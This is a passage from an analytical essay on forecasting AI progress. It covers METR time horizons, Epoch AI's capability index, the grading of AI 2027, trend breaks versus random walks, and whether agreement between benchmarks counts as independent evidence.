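The survey also invited respondents to give 80% intervals. About 81% of the 684 intervals for the five benchmarks contained the actual score, close to the intended 80%. The share was 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Only 58% of the intervals for the revenue of leading AI companies contained the actual figure.

This calibration is better than the textbook formula for a fitted line would predict. But the 684 intervals are for only five outcomes, so they amount to five tests, and one surprising outcome can make hundreds of intervals wrong at once. The OSWorld outcome also rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its review, so the coverage for that benchmark may now be lower than the reported 86%.

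Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 by the end of 2025, a year earlier than their central forecast but inside the interval. The interval spans almost eight years, so the result was likely to fall inside it, and a range that wide is of little use for planning.

### METR's seven-month doubling

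When METR first published its estimate in March 2025 that models' time horizons double every seven months, the best model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a horizon of 56 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Sonnet. At the seven-month pace, Opus would have had a horizon of 2.3 hours, but METR measured 4.8 hours on the same tasks.

METR's forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1, and the no-change forecast by a factor of 5.2. Measured in doublings, METR's error was about 54% smaller, which is its skill relative to the no-change forecast. The drift forecast, which extends the average past pace, is almost the same as METR's. The rise from GPT-2's 2 seconds in February 2019 to Sonnet's 56 minutes is 10.7 doublings in six years, or one every 6.7 months. The comparison therefore cannot show whether fitting a line improved on using the average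 past pace.

Measurement error might explain the miss on the old tasks, where the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 21 hours. On the enlarged task suite of January 2026, Sonnet's horizon was 60 minutes, so the same calculation gives 2.4 hours. This is just below the new interval for Opus 4.5, which began at 2.8 hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times on the two suites. The new suite has no results for pre-2023 models, so the first row uses those models' old estimates in both columns.

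| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fit to the whole record still gives a doubling time of about six and a half months, even though recent models had improved faster than that. A few new points change the slope of a long record only slightly, so a stable doubling time is poor evidence that forecasts based on it have been accurate. The choice of which period to fit matters far more. In a year, the horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days and 6.9-fold if it doubles every 131 days.

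Some of the apparent acceleration also came from the change in tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the slope since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who had predicted growth on the old tasks would score worse on the new ones, even if the models had improved exactly as expected.

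### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at just under five hours. A no-change forecast for December would have been about 5 hours, and a drift forecast that assumed doubling every seven months would have been about 18. Cotra raised the figure to 24 because the pace might have increased.

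In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, because the old pace gives about 6 hours for February, which is inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also relied on results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, though only four reliably. Outside METR's suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

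Cotra's revision treats the February gain as permanent, as a random walk does. A forecaster who expected a fixed trend, doubling every seven months, would have kept the December forecast close to 18 hours and expected the lead over that trend to fade. Starting from 12 hours in February, doubling every seven months gives 35 hours by the end of December, doubling every 131 days gives 68, and doubling every 89 days gives about 156. To reach 100 hours, the horizon would have to double at least every 107 days, so Cotra was also expecting something close to the pace since 2024.

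We can't tell from METR's old chart whether that was right. *The Customer Is the Builder* reports that the chart's highest estimate is 17.4 hours, for a model from April 2026. That is above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, and the November 2026 chart uses different tasks. If the April estimate is roughly correct, the record took less than four months to reach the level that the seven-month pace implied for December.

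### AI 2027

The forecasts in *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress for 2025 than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this detailed scenario in April 2025. It describes AI progress speeding up until AI systems take over AI research in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026), the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

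That figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group prefers its lower figure, which weights each category of prediction equally, because it considers computing power less informative about the pace of AI.

The clearest failure was the SWE-bench Verified forecast, the only one here that did worse than assuming no progress. In the scenario, the score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual result was 74.5%. The forecast missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5, so its skill was about minus 320%. At the end of the year, the record was still 4 points short of 85%.

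The time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's April 2025 model. But the graph the group originally published contained an error and showed a faster path, and actual progress ran at 0.66 times that pace. Whether the forecast was near-perfect or poor therefore depends on whether it is taken from the model or the published graph.

The AI Futures Project's longer-range forecasts have also changed direction. They moved later during 2025. Then the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one forecaster's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included METR's new task suite and the results of three new models. Forecasts that move by a year or more after a few measurements should have error bands at least that wide.

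### Mostly too low, but few separate tests

Forecasters who extended past trends have mostly underestimated progress. Six of the eight forecasts in the table for the end of 2025 were too low, and so were the extrapolations of METR's time horizon. On the ECI, the trend forecasts from June 2024 and June 2026 were also much too low. The main exceptions are SWE-bench Verified, where three forecasts were too high, and *AI 2027*, which assumed a faster pace instead of extending the old one.

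Most of these forecasts were too low, but their errors may share a cause, so they are weak grounds for raising the next forecast. Nearly all of them date from between late 2024 and early 2026, when developers were rapidly improving reasoning models, and the same few models set many of the records. If those improvements made progress faster than expected, they would have made most of the forecasts too low together. Someone who had raised every forecast in early 2025 would have done better on Cybench but worse on SWE-bench Verified.

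The small number of separate periods limits the evidence, so more forecasts about the same months would add little. METR's record began in 2019, which allows at most seven non-overlapping one-year forecasts, and the early years have too few models to fit a trend. The ECI comparison had only three such periods. Both of its large misses were too low, but if a method were equally likely to miss high or low, two large misses would both be too low a quarter of the time.

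## Changes of pace and the choice of curve

The ECI forecasts had their largest errors when the record rose faster than it had before. Such a change of pace could be a structural break, in which a real trend switches to a new fixed pace, a smooth acceleration, in which the pace keeps rising, or a wandering drift, in which the pace itself moves unpredictably. These explanations fit the past about equally well but lead to different forecasts.

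### The 2024 acceleration

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models that had set an ECI record since December 2021. It tried 5,000 dates for the join and kept the one that gave the best least-squares fit, 8 April 2024. The pace rose at that date from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two rates. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, by 40% from October.

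If this was a break, the record should gain about 31 points in the two years from November 2025. If the pace was instead climbing steadily, by about 3.6 points a year each year, the gain should be about 44 points. If the drift wanders, the central forecast is nearly the same as for a break, because the pace is as likely to fall as to rise, but the error band is much wider.

The results so far are mixed. The record rose 9.4 points from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while a break implied a rise of 8.6 points and a smooth acceleration implied 10.8. Claude Fable 5.2 then brought the total gain to 21 points by 9 November, compared with the 15 implied by a break and the just under 20 implied by a smooth acceleration. The later result favours smooth acceleration, but it rests on one score, which Epoch AI calculated with a new method.

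### Broken trends and random walks

In 1989, Pierre Perron showed why a broken trend can look like a random walk in a unit-root test. Suppose a series follows one line and then a steeper one. A single line fitted to the whole series leaves deviations that last for years, because the series starts above the line, falls below it around the bend and ends above it. The test therefore estimates a φ close to 1, and a longer record doesn't help if it still includes the bend. When Perron allowed for a one-off change at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, the test rejected a unit root in most of the American series in which Nelson and Plosser had found one.

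Perron had chosen those dates knowing what had happened, and Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews objected to this in 1992. Almost any random walk seems to bend somewhere, so an analyst who looks for a bend will find one. Their test computes a statistic for every possible date, keeps the one that most favours a broken trend, and compares it with the results of the same search on random walks. To reject a random walk in favour of a trend with a change of slope, an analyst needs a statistic below about −4.0 if the date was fixed in advance at the middle of a long record, and below about −4.4 if it was found by searching. Several of Perron's rejections did not meet the stricter threshold.

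Epoch AI also found its date for the change of pace by searching. It then compared the hinged line with a single line on two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The hinged line was favoured by 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. But as Epoch AI used them, both scores assume that the record's deviations from the line are independent of one another, which is false if the record follows a random walk.

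The AIC figures imply that adding the hinge reduced the sum of squared distances from the line by about 42%. If the deviations were independent, a hinge at the midpoint of 17 equally spaced values would reduce it by only 7% on average. For a random walk with constant drift, however, the same hinge reduces it by about 38%, and choosing the best-fitting date reduces it further. The improvement Epoch AI found is therefore about what a random walk would produce without any change in drift.

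Comparing the two paces directly gives a similar answer. If a year's shocks typically add up to 4.6 points, as they did among the reasoning models, the difference between the two paces has a standard error of about 4.7 points a year. The observed difference of 7.1 points a year is only 1.5 times that, before allowing for the search. The early record was also more erratic. GPT-3.5 raised it by almost 9 points in March 2022, less than seven weeks after the previous record. The 2024 acceleration is therefore compatible with a constant drift, but the data are too weak to rule out a real break.

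### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A better test is whether a curve that allows for acceleration forecasts better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran one on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming. Its eight candidates were:

- a single straight line
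- separate lines for reasoning models and other models
- a line with at most one bend, if BIC favoured the bend
- five smoothly accelerating curves, from one only slightly steeper than a line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of a record, scored its forecasts of later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. Before running the test, they chose forecast error over the next six months as the main measure. They also repeated the analysis on daily values interpolated between records, to check that more frequent releases weren't making progress look faster than it was.

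Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on all three measures. Epoch AI counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of trials that left out part of the data. It concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

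The single line performed best on WeirdML V2. This benchmark gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't recently trained for. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

The candidates included neither a no-change forecast nor a drift forecast. To see how much this matters, we add both to a small version of the test, using the ECI scores from September 2026. The table shows the typical error, in points, for records set in the six months after each date. The single line and the drift forecast both start from GPT-4.

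| Forecast | From 17 Dec 2024 | From 7 Aug 2025 | From 11 Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 6.7 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Line through reasoning models only | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Drift forecast | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| No change | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

The reasoning line beats the single line on all three dates, which agrees with Epoch AI's result. But the drift forecast is far more accurate than either on the first date and about as accurate as the reasoning line on the other two. The single line does badly mainly because the old, low scores pull it down. In December 2024 it was about 6 points below the record o1 had just set. The reasoning line leaves out those scores and the drift forecast starts from the latest record, so neither has this problem.

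Over longer periods, the pace matters more than the starting point, and the ten-month forecasts from August 2025 were best when they used only reasoning models. So the separate line probably captured a faster pace, but a six-month test against a single line exaggerates how much that helped.

### Whether the reasoning label uses hindsight

One advantage of the label over a date found by search is that it is based on how the models work, not on their scores. It was clear in September 2024 that o1-mini was a new kind of model.

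It was much harder to see that reasoning models needed a separate trend line. In December 2024 that line would have rested on two record-setters, o1-mini and o1. It would have risen 23 points a year, which is why its forecasts in the table's first column were 3 to 6 points too high. The pace of 14 points a year became clear only after more releases. And if reasoning models had stayed on the old trend, few analysts would now think of splitting the record where they first appeared.

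Epoch AI acknowledges that the label doesn't isolate a single change either. Over the same few months, developers also began using more computing power to run their models and relied more on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. To predict when the fast trend will end, a forecaster needs to know which of these changes caused it.

Epoch AI's hinge also seems to come too early for the reasoning explanation. The 90% interval for its date ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before o1-mini came out. The explanation could still be right, because the analysis fitted two lines that had to meet. If the record jumped in September 2024, two joined lines could follow the jump only by bending before it.

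For forecasting, the bigger weakness is that the split cannot predict the next jump. In August 2024 it would have had only the slow line. Whenever developers make a major change in how they build models, someone using the split today has to decide whether to start a third line, before there are enough scores to fit one.

### How soon an acceleration would be visible

Ho and colleagues used simulations to measure how quickly they could detect a doubling in the pace of improvement with their index. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, made the models' abilities improve faster from 2027, and tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities from the scores and fitted a line with one change of slope to the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the change exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

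When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the alarm came within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated.

However, the method raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds of a doubling by only about 2.6, raising a 10% probability to 23%. The simulated abilities also varied independently around their trend. If deviations from the trend persisted instead, false alarms would probably be more common, because long runs above or below a line look like changes of slope.

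On the real data, the same method found a hinge in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That is just short of the researchers' preset threshold of 2. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

### Curves that agree about the past

The choice among smooth curves is just as uncertain for time horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. Their scores for predicting held-out results are too close to choose between them. Some forecasters associate a 50% time horizon of 125 years with fully automated programming. The S-curve almost never reaches that level, and the table shows when the other three do.

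| Curve | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes about ten and a half doublings. Those doublings take nearly four years on the straight line and about two on the quadratic.

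Small bends inside a record become enormous outside it. Suppose the true path contains a term ct², and a forecaster fits a straight line to T years of data. At either end of the data, the path is cT²/6 above the line. A further h years on, it is above the line by

c(h² + hT + T²/6)

With two years of data and a forecast four years ahead, the gap between a curved trend and a straight line fitted to the same data is 37 times as large at the forecast date as at the ends of the record. A bend that lifts the ends of the record a tenth of a doubling above the line is far too small to notice when individual horizons are uncertain by a factor of 2, but it changes the forecast by 3.7 doublings, or a factor of 13.

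The apparent bend depends most on the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. In March 2026, METR tried other reasonable ways of relating success to task length, and some cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 7. A reduction of either size is more than half a doubling, which is enough to turn an accelerating curve into a straight line.

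In the comments on the reanalysis, a METR researcher replied that it had left out models from before 2023, and said he or she expected a line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole range. When the author refitted the curves with the older models included, their scores moved even closer together, but the early models introduced a kink that none of the smooth curves followed well. Adding the older models therefore doesn't show which curve fits best, partly because it again raises the question of whether the trend has a break.

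### Whether the vertical axis can show acceleration

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on the axis represent equal amounts of progress. On METR's axis, the distance from 2 minutes to 30 is unusually easy to cover. The record rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, which covers most of that range, so steady progress could have looked like an acceleration in those years.

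This mostly doesn't affect METR's chart, since its horizons almost match the rescaled abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated. The easy stretch therefore doesn't cause the bend in METR's trend. But the match means the chart is better understood as showing ability on METR's tasks than the length of task a model can do. Difficulty may not keep rising evenly beyond 30 hours, where METR's old suite had no tasks.

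A more radical objection is that no choice of scale can support claims about acceleration, because test results only rank the models and the analyst's assumptions determine the size of the gaps between them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's lead of about 7 hours over Opus 4.5 exceeds all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but is a little over one doubling on a logarithmic scale.

For the ECI, Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve that converts ability into scores with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and the line predicted held-out scores about as well. We therefore can't tell from these data which curve is right, or which spacing of abilities. A change in the benchmarks could also bend the trend. If newer benchmarks concentrate on the skills that developers are improving fastest, the scale measures something slightly different after 2024 than it did before.

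The best reply is that forecasting doesn't need a true scale of capability. The date on which a model first scores 90% on a benchmark, or first completes half of a set of month-long tasks, is the same on any scale that keeps the models in order. Forecasters can therefore choose whichever scale has given the most accurate dates in backtests, as economists do when they take logarithms of prices. This is a good defence of trend forecasts, but anyone who relies on it has to give up the claim that capability itself has accelerated.

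Timing different models over the same part of the scale partly recovers that claim. In Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, the record took 644 days to rise from GPT-4's 125.8 to o1's 142.3. The Chinese company DeepSeek covered nearly the same range, from 125.5 to 141.7, in 386 days ending in May 2025. Stretching the axis cannot change that comparison. However, the comparison does not show that the leaders accelerated, because a follower can learn from the leaders' earlier work.

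### Why the drift may not stay constant

Research on AI development provides a separate reason to expect changes of pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public ECI record rose at about 1.4 times its previous pace over roughly the same year.

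*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

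If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, the pace of progress depends on how capable models already are. That would be a reason to favour an accelerating curve, apart from its fit to a few data points. But shortages of compute or good training tasks could slow progress, so a cautious forecaster should let the drift rise or fall.

Letting the drift move widens the long-range error band considerably. If the drift takes independent steps of its own, with a typical size of ω over a year, the forecast variance gains an extra term:

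ω²τ³ ÷ 3

where τ is the number of years ahead. Suppose the ECI's pace typically shifts by 3 points a year over the course of a year. After one year this adds a typical error of 1.7 points, much less than the 4.6 from ordinary shocks. After four years it adds 13.9 points, compared with 9.2 from the shocks. A record of only a few years says very little about the size of ω, so a forecaster should show how the band changes under several values.

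## Whether agreement between benchmarks is independent evidence

A forecaster with one short record can look to other benchmarks for more evidence. If scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge all rise together, a quirk of one test is unlikely to be the cause. Benchmarks do tend to agree. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. They fitted the relation to about 60% of the models and used the rest to check it.

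Much of this agreement may come from differences in the models' release dates. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations, because models from 2025 will outscore models from 2019 on almost any test.

### Why rising records agree

Granger and Newbold's unrelated random walks seemed to predict one another, and using ranks instead of the values themselves does little to fix this. In *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, Xie and Zhu (2026) simulated 5,000 pairs of independent walks with 2,000 values each. The ordinary correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 40% of the pairs, and Spearman's rank correlation, the kind Epoch AI uses, was that strong in 37%. As the walks grew from 100 values to 2,000, the average squared rank correlation stayed at about 0.22. For the changes from one value to the next, it fell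 from 0.01 to less than 0.001.

Those walks had no drift, so about half of the correlations were negative. Frontier records only rise, which makes the problem worse. Two unrelated records of 13 values, with gains that vary by about as much as the average gain, will have a correlation of about 0.94, because a straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation in each. A correlation that high between two frontier records would show little more than that both had risen.

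### Changes and cointegration

If one ability lies behind two benchmarks, an unusually large gain on one should come with an unusually large gain on the other. Comparing changes instead of levels tests this directly, but measurement error weakens the result:

observed correlation = true correlation × σ² ÷ (σ² + 2v)

Here σ² is the variance of the true changes and v is the variance of the error in each score, both assumed equal for the two benchmarks. If v equals σ², a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as 0.3. With only 12 changes, unrelated benchmarks would often show a correlation that large by chance.

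Economists also test whether two series are cointegrated, which means that each one wanders but some combination of them does not. Suppose that an ability Cₜ follows a random walk and that two benchmarks measure it on different scales:

aₜ = Cₜ + uₜ

bₜ = 2Cₜ + wₜ

where uₜ and wₜ are deviations that fade. Then bₜ − 2aₜ equals wₜ − 2uₜ, and the random walk has cancelled out. Either benchmark could end up anywhere, but b will stay close to twice a. *Spurious factor analysis* (2020), a post on the econometrician Francis Diebold's blog, notes that regressions between wandering series are not spurious when the series are cointegrated. Such series also have common factors, meaning that a few hidden variables produce the wandering in all of them. *Non-stationary Financial Risk Factors and Macroeconomic Vulnerability for the UK* (2024) relies on this equivalence to analyse many economic series at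 once.

The standard test estimates the multiplier (2 in this example) by regression and then runs a unit-root test on the residuals. It needs stricter critical values than an ordinary unit-root test because fitting the regression yields the combination that looks most stable. The test would have very little power on records of a dozen values.

Even clear evidence of cointegration would not show that progress follows a fixed trend line, since both benchmarks in the example follow the random walk in C. Agreement between benchmarks can therefore be evidence that the scores measure something in common, but it can't show whether progress follows a trend line or a random walk with drift.

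### Factors in unrelated series

Researchers comparing many benchmarks usually look for a factor, a single hidden variable that accounts for much of the variation in all the scores. Unrelated random walks appear to have such factors too. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that a few components can account for nearly all the variation in wandering series that have no common factor, and that the usual criteria for counting factors then wrongly indicate that common factors exist. *Beware of Spurious Factors* puts the first component's share of the variation at about 61%.

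That figure makes some published results look less impressive. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of the ECI's raw data captures about half the variance. Epoch AI checked it against random data of the same shape, a method called parallel analysis. This rules out a factor produced by pure noise, but not one produced by series that wander or rise together.

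Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always repeat the analysis on the changes in each series. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, propose forecasting each series from its own past and looking for common factors in the forecast errors. For short records, they recommend forecasting less far ahead, because the errors of long-range forecasts overlap and can bring back the spurious factors.

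AI researchers have an advantage that economists usually lack, because developers may release dozens of models in a month, some much better than others, while there is only one US economy to observe. If, among models released in the same month, those that do well on one benchmark also do well on another, the passage of time cannot be the reason.

### Adjusting for release date

*One Capability or Many?* (Louis Yiven Zhu, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. It uses a leaderboard snapshot from 6 July 2026, with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as a particular level of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

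Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis indicated one factor. A single factor would account for 100% of the common variance (the variation that benchmarks share) by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5%. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that first factor (R² = 0.505).

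Zhu then regressed each benchmark on release date and repeated the analysis on the residuals. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The analysis plan had predicted a drop of at least 15 points, so the actual drop of 14.9 narrowly missed. Its 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The result depended on which models Zhu included:

| Models | Adjusted for | Drop in share (points) |
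|---|---|---|
| 96 configurations | Date | 14.9 |
| 89 models, one setting each | Date | 24.1 |
| 58 with known training compute | Date | 16.5 |
| 58 with known training compute | Date and compute | 9.3 |

The near miss matters little, because Zhu discloses that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of an earlier study, and the interval is too wide to distinguish a 15-point drop from no drop. The share is also an awkward measure of the influence of date. Adjusting for both date and compute must remove at least as much variation from every benchmark as adjusting for date alone, yet the share fell by less. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variation they have in common, but that would not explain why removing both has a smaller effect than removing one.

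The study's other test is more informative. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, testing on models left out of the fit. Release date and model size alone gave an R² of 0.46. Adding a simple average of the other benchmarks raised it to 0.77, and using three factors instead of the average raised it to 0.81. A model's scores on other benchmarks are therefore much more informative than its release date and size. The advantage of three factors over the average was small but statistically significant, both overall and on three of the four hidden benchmarks. It disappeared when Zhu replaced linear regression with decision-tree methods, which predicted less accurately.

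Some of the predictability comes from overlap between tests. When Zhu hid one version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, another version remained among the predictors. Zhu did not try hiding all four economic benchmarks together. Zhu also predicted one score from other scores of the same model, which is much easier than predicting the scores of models that do not yet exist.

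### What the adjustment removes

Adjusting for date removes real progress along with coincidental agreement. Later models have better training data and algorithms. If these improve every skill, part of the true common ability rises with the date, and subtracting the date trend removes that part too.

Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability, each with independent error whose variance is a quarter of the ability's variance. Their correlation is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. If release date explains half the variance in ability, adjusting for date leaves a correlation of 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or 0.67. Now suppose the benchmarks share only a rise over time, which explains 80% of the variance in each. Their correlation is again 0.8, but it falls to zero after the adjustment. Only the correlation that remains after adjusting for date therefore helps distinguish the two cases, because the part that disappears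 could come from either.

Kearns (2026) made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using data from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tests. Kearns fitted an S-curve relating each task's scores to the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Removing this size trend from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

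Kearns interprets the dominant factor in such data as a proxy for model size. That interpretation seems too strong, because three quarters of the average correlation remained after controlling for size, and size explained less than half of the variation in the factor. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since models of equal size can be trained on very different amounts of data. Many of the models are also probably variants of a few originals, so there are far fewer than 4,395 independent cases.

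Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the link between benchmarks is pure coincidence. Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, even after allowing for date or size.

### A common ability can stop growing

That finding is not evidence about how fast models will improve, because the correlations among models released this month would be the same whether next year's best model gained 5 points on the ECI or 30.

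The reason for the common factor matters more for forecasting. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, with a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, broad progress would continue only while developers could afford to work on every ability.

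A second, much weaker component in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The models at the agentic extreme are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than the ECI's method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Anthropic's emphasis on programming apparently did not bring equal gains elsewhere.

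### The same models and the same bend

The records also share causes. A new training method can raise scores on dozens of benchmarks within months, as reasoning models did, and if it stops working, progress on all of them will slow at the same time. Companies copy one another's methods and depend on similar chips, so records from different developers are not independent either.

The ECI also overlaps with the benchmarks that seem to support it, because it is calculated from them. Its median correlation with them is 0.90, which Epoch AI says is to be expected. METR's time horizon is a better check because it comes from METR's own tasks, but it covers many of the same models. The R² of 0.85 between the ECI and the time horizon compares their levels across years of progress, so it cannot show that their shorter-term changes match.

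The ECI and METR's time horizon might agree that progress accelerated in 2024 because they share a fault in measurement. *General capability* argues that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they test. Designers want tasks that current models fail and the next ones might pass. A shift towards benchmarks that suit newer models could make the ECI rise faster. METR's tasks could have the same effect on its time horizon, since the short tasks test single actions and the longer ones require many steps. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, the measured time horizon will grow faster when models reach them.

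This explanation is plausible but unproven. WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration, which fits the explanation, but a single benchmark is weak evidence. A better test would refit both measures using only tasks that existed before 2024 and check whether the bend remains. But models have nearly solved many of those tasks, so the comparison might cover only a short period. Until someone distinguishes between the two explanations, the matching bends should count as little more than one observation.

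### How many independent histories remain

Suppose k benchmarks give equally accurate forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. The effective number of independent forecasts is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to twelve benchmarks, using the average correlations from the two studies as rough guesses for ρ.

| Value of ρ | Effective number | Reduction in typical error from averaging |
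|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | 71% |
| 0.48 (Kearns, after adjusting for size) | 1.9 | 28% |
| 0.79 (Zhu, unadjusted) | 1.2 | 10% |

If these guesses are right, twelve benchmarks provide about as much evidence as one or two independent histories. The calculation should use the correlation between forecast errors, which could be higher or lower than the correlation between models' scores. Forecast errors would probably be highly correlated after a change that affects all models, such as a shortage of compute, and less correlated after one that mainly helps programming.

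Pooling benchmarks is still worthwhile because it averages out luck on individual tests and gives a better estimate of where the frontier is now. It helps much less in predicting where the frontier will be in two years, and the record of a separate field of AI could be more useful for that than another dozen tests of language models. Go programs are one candidate, since AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else.
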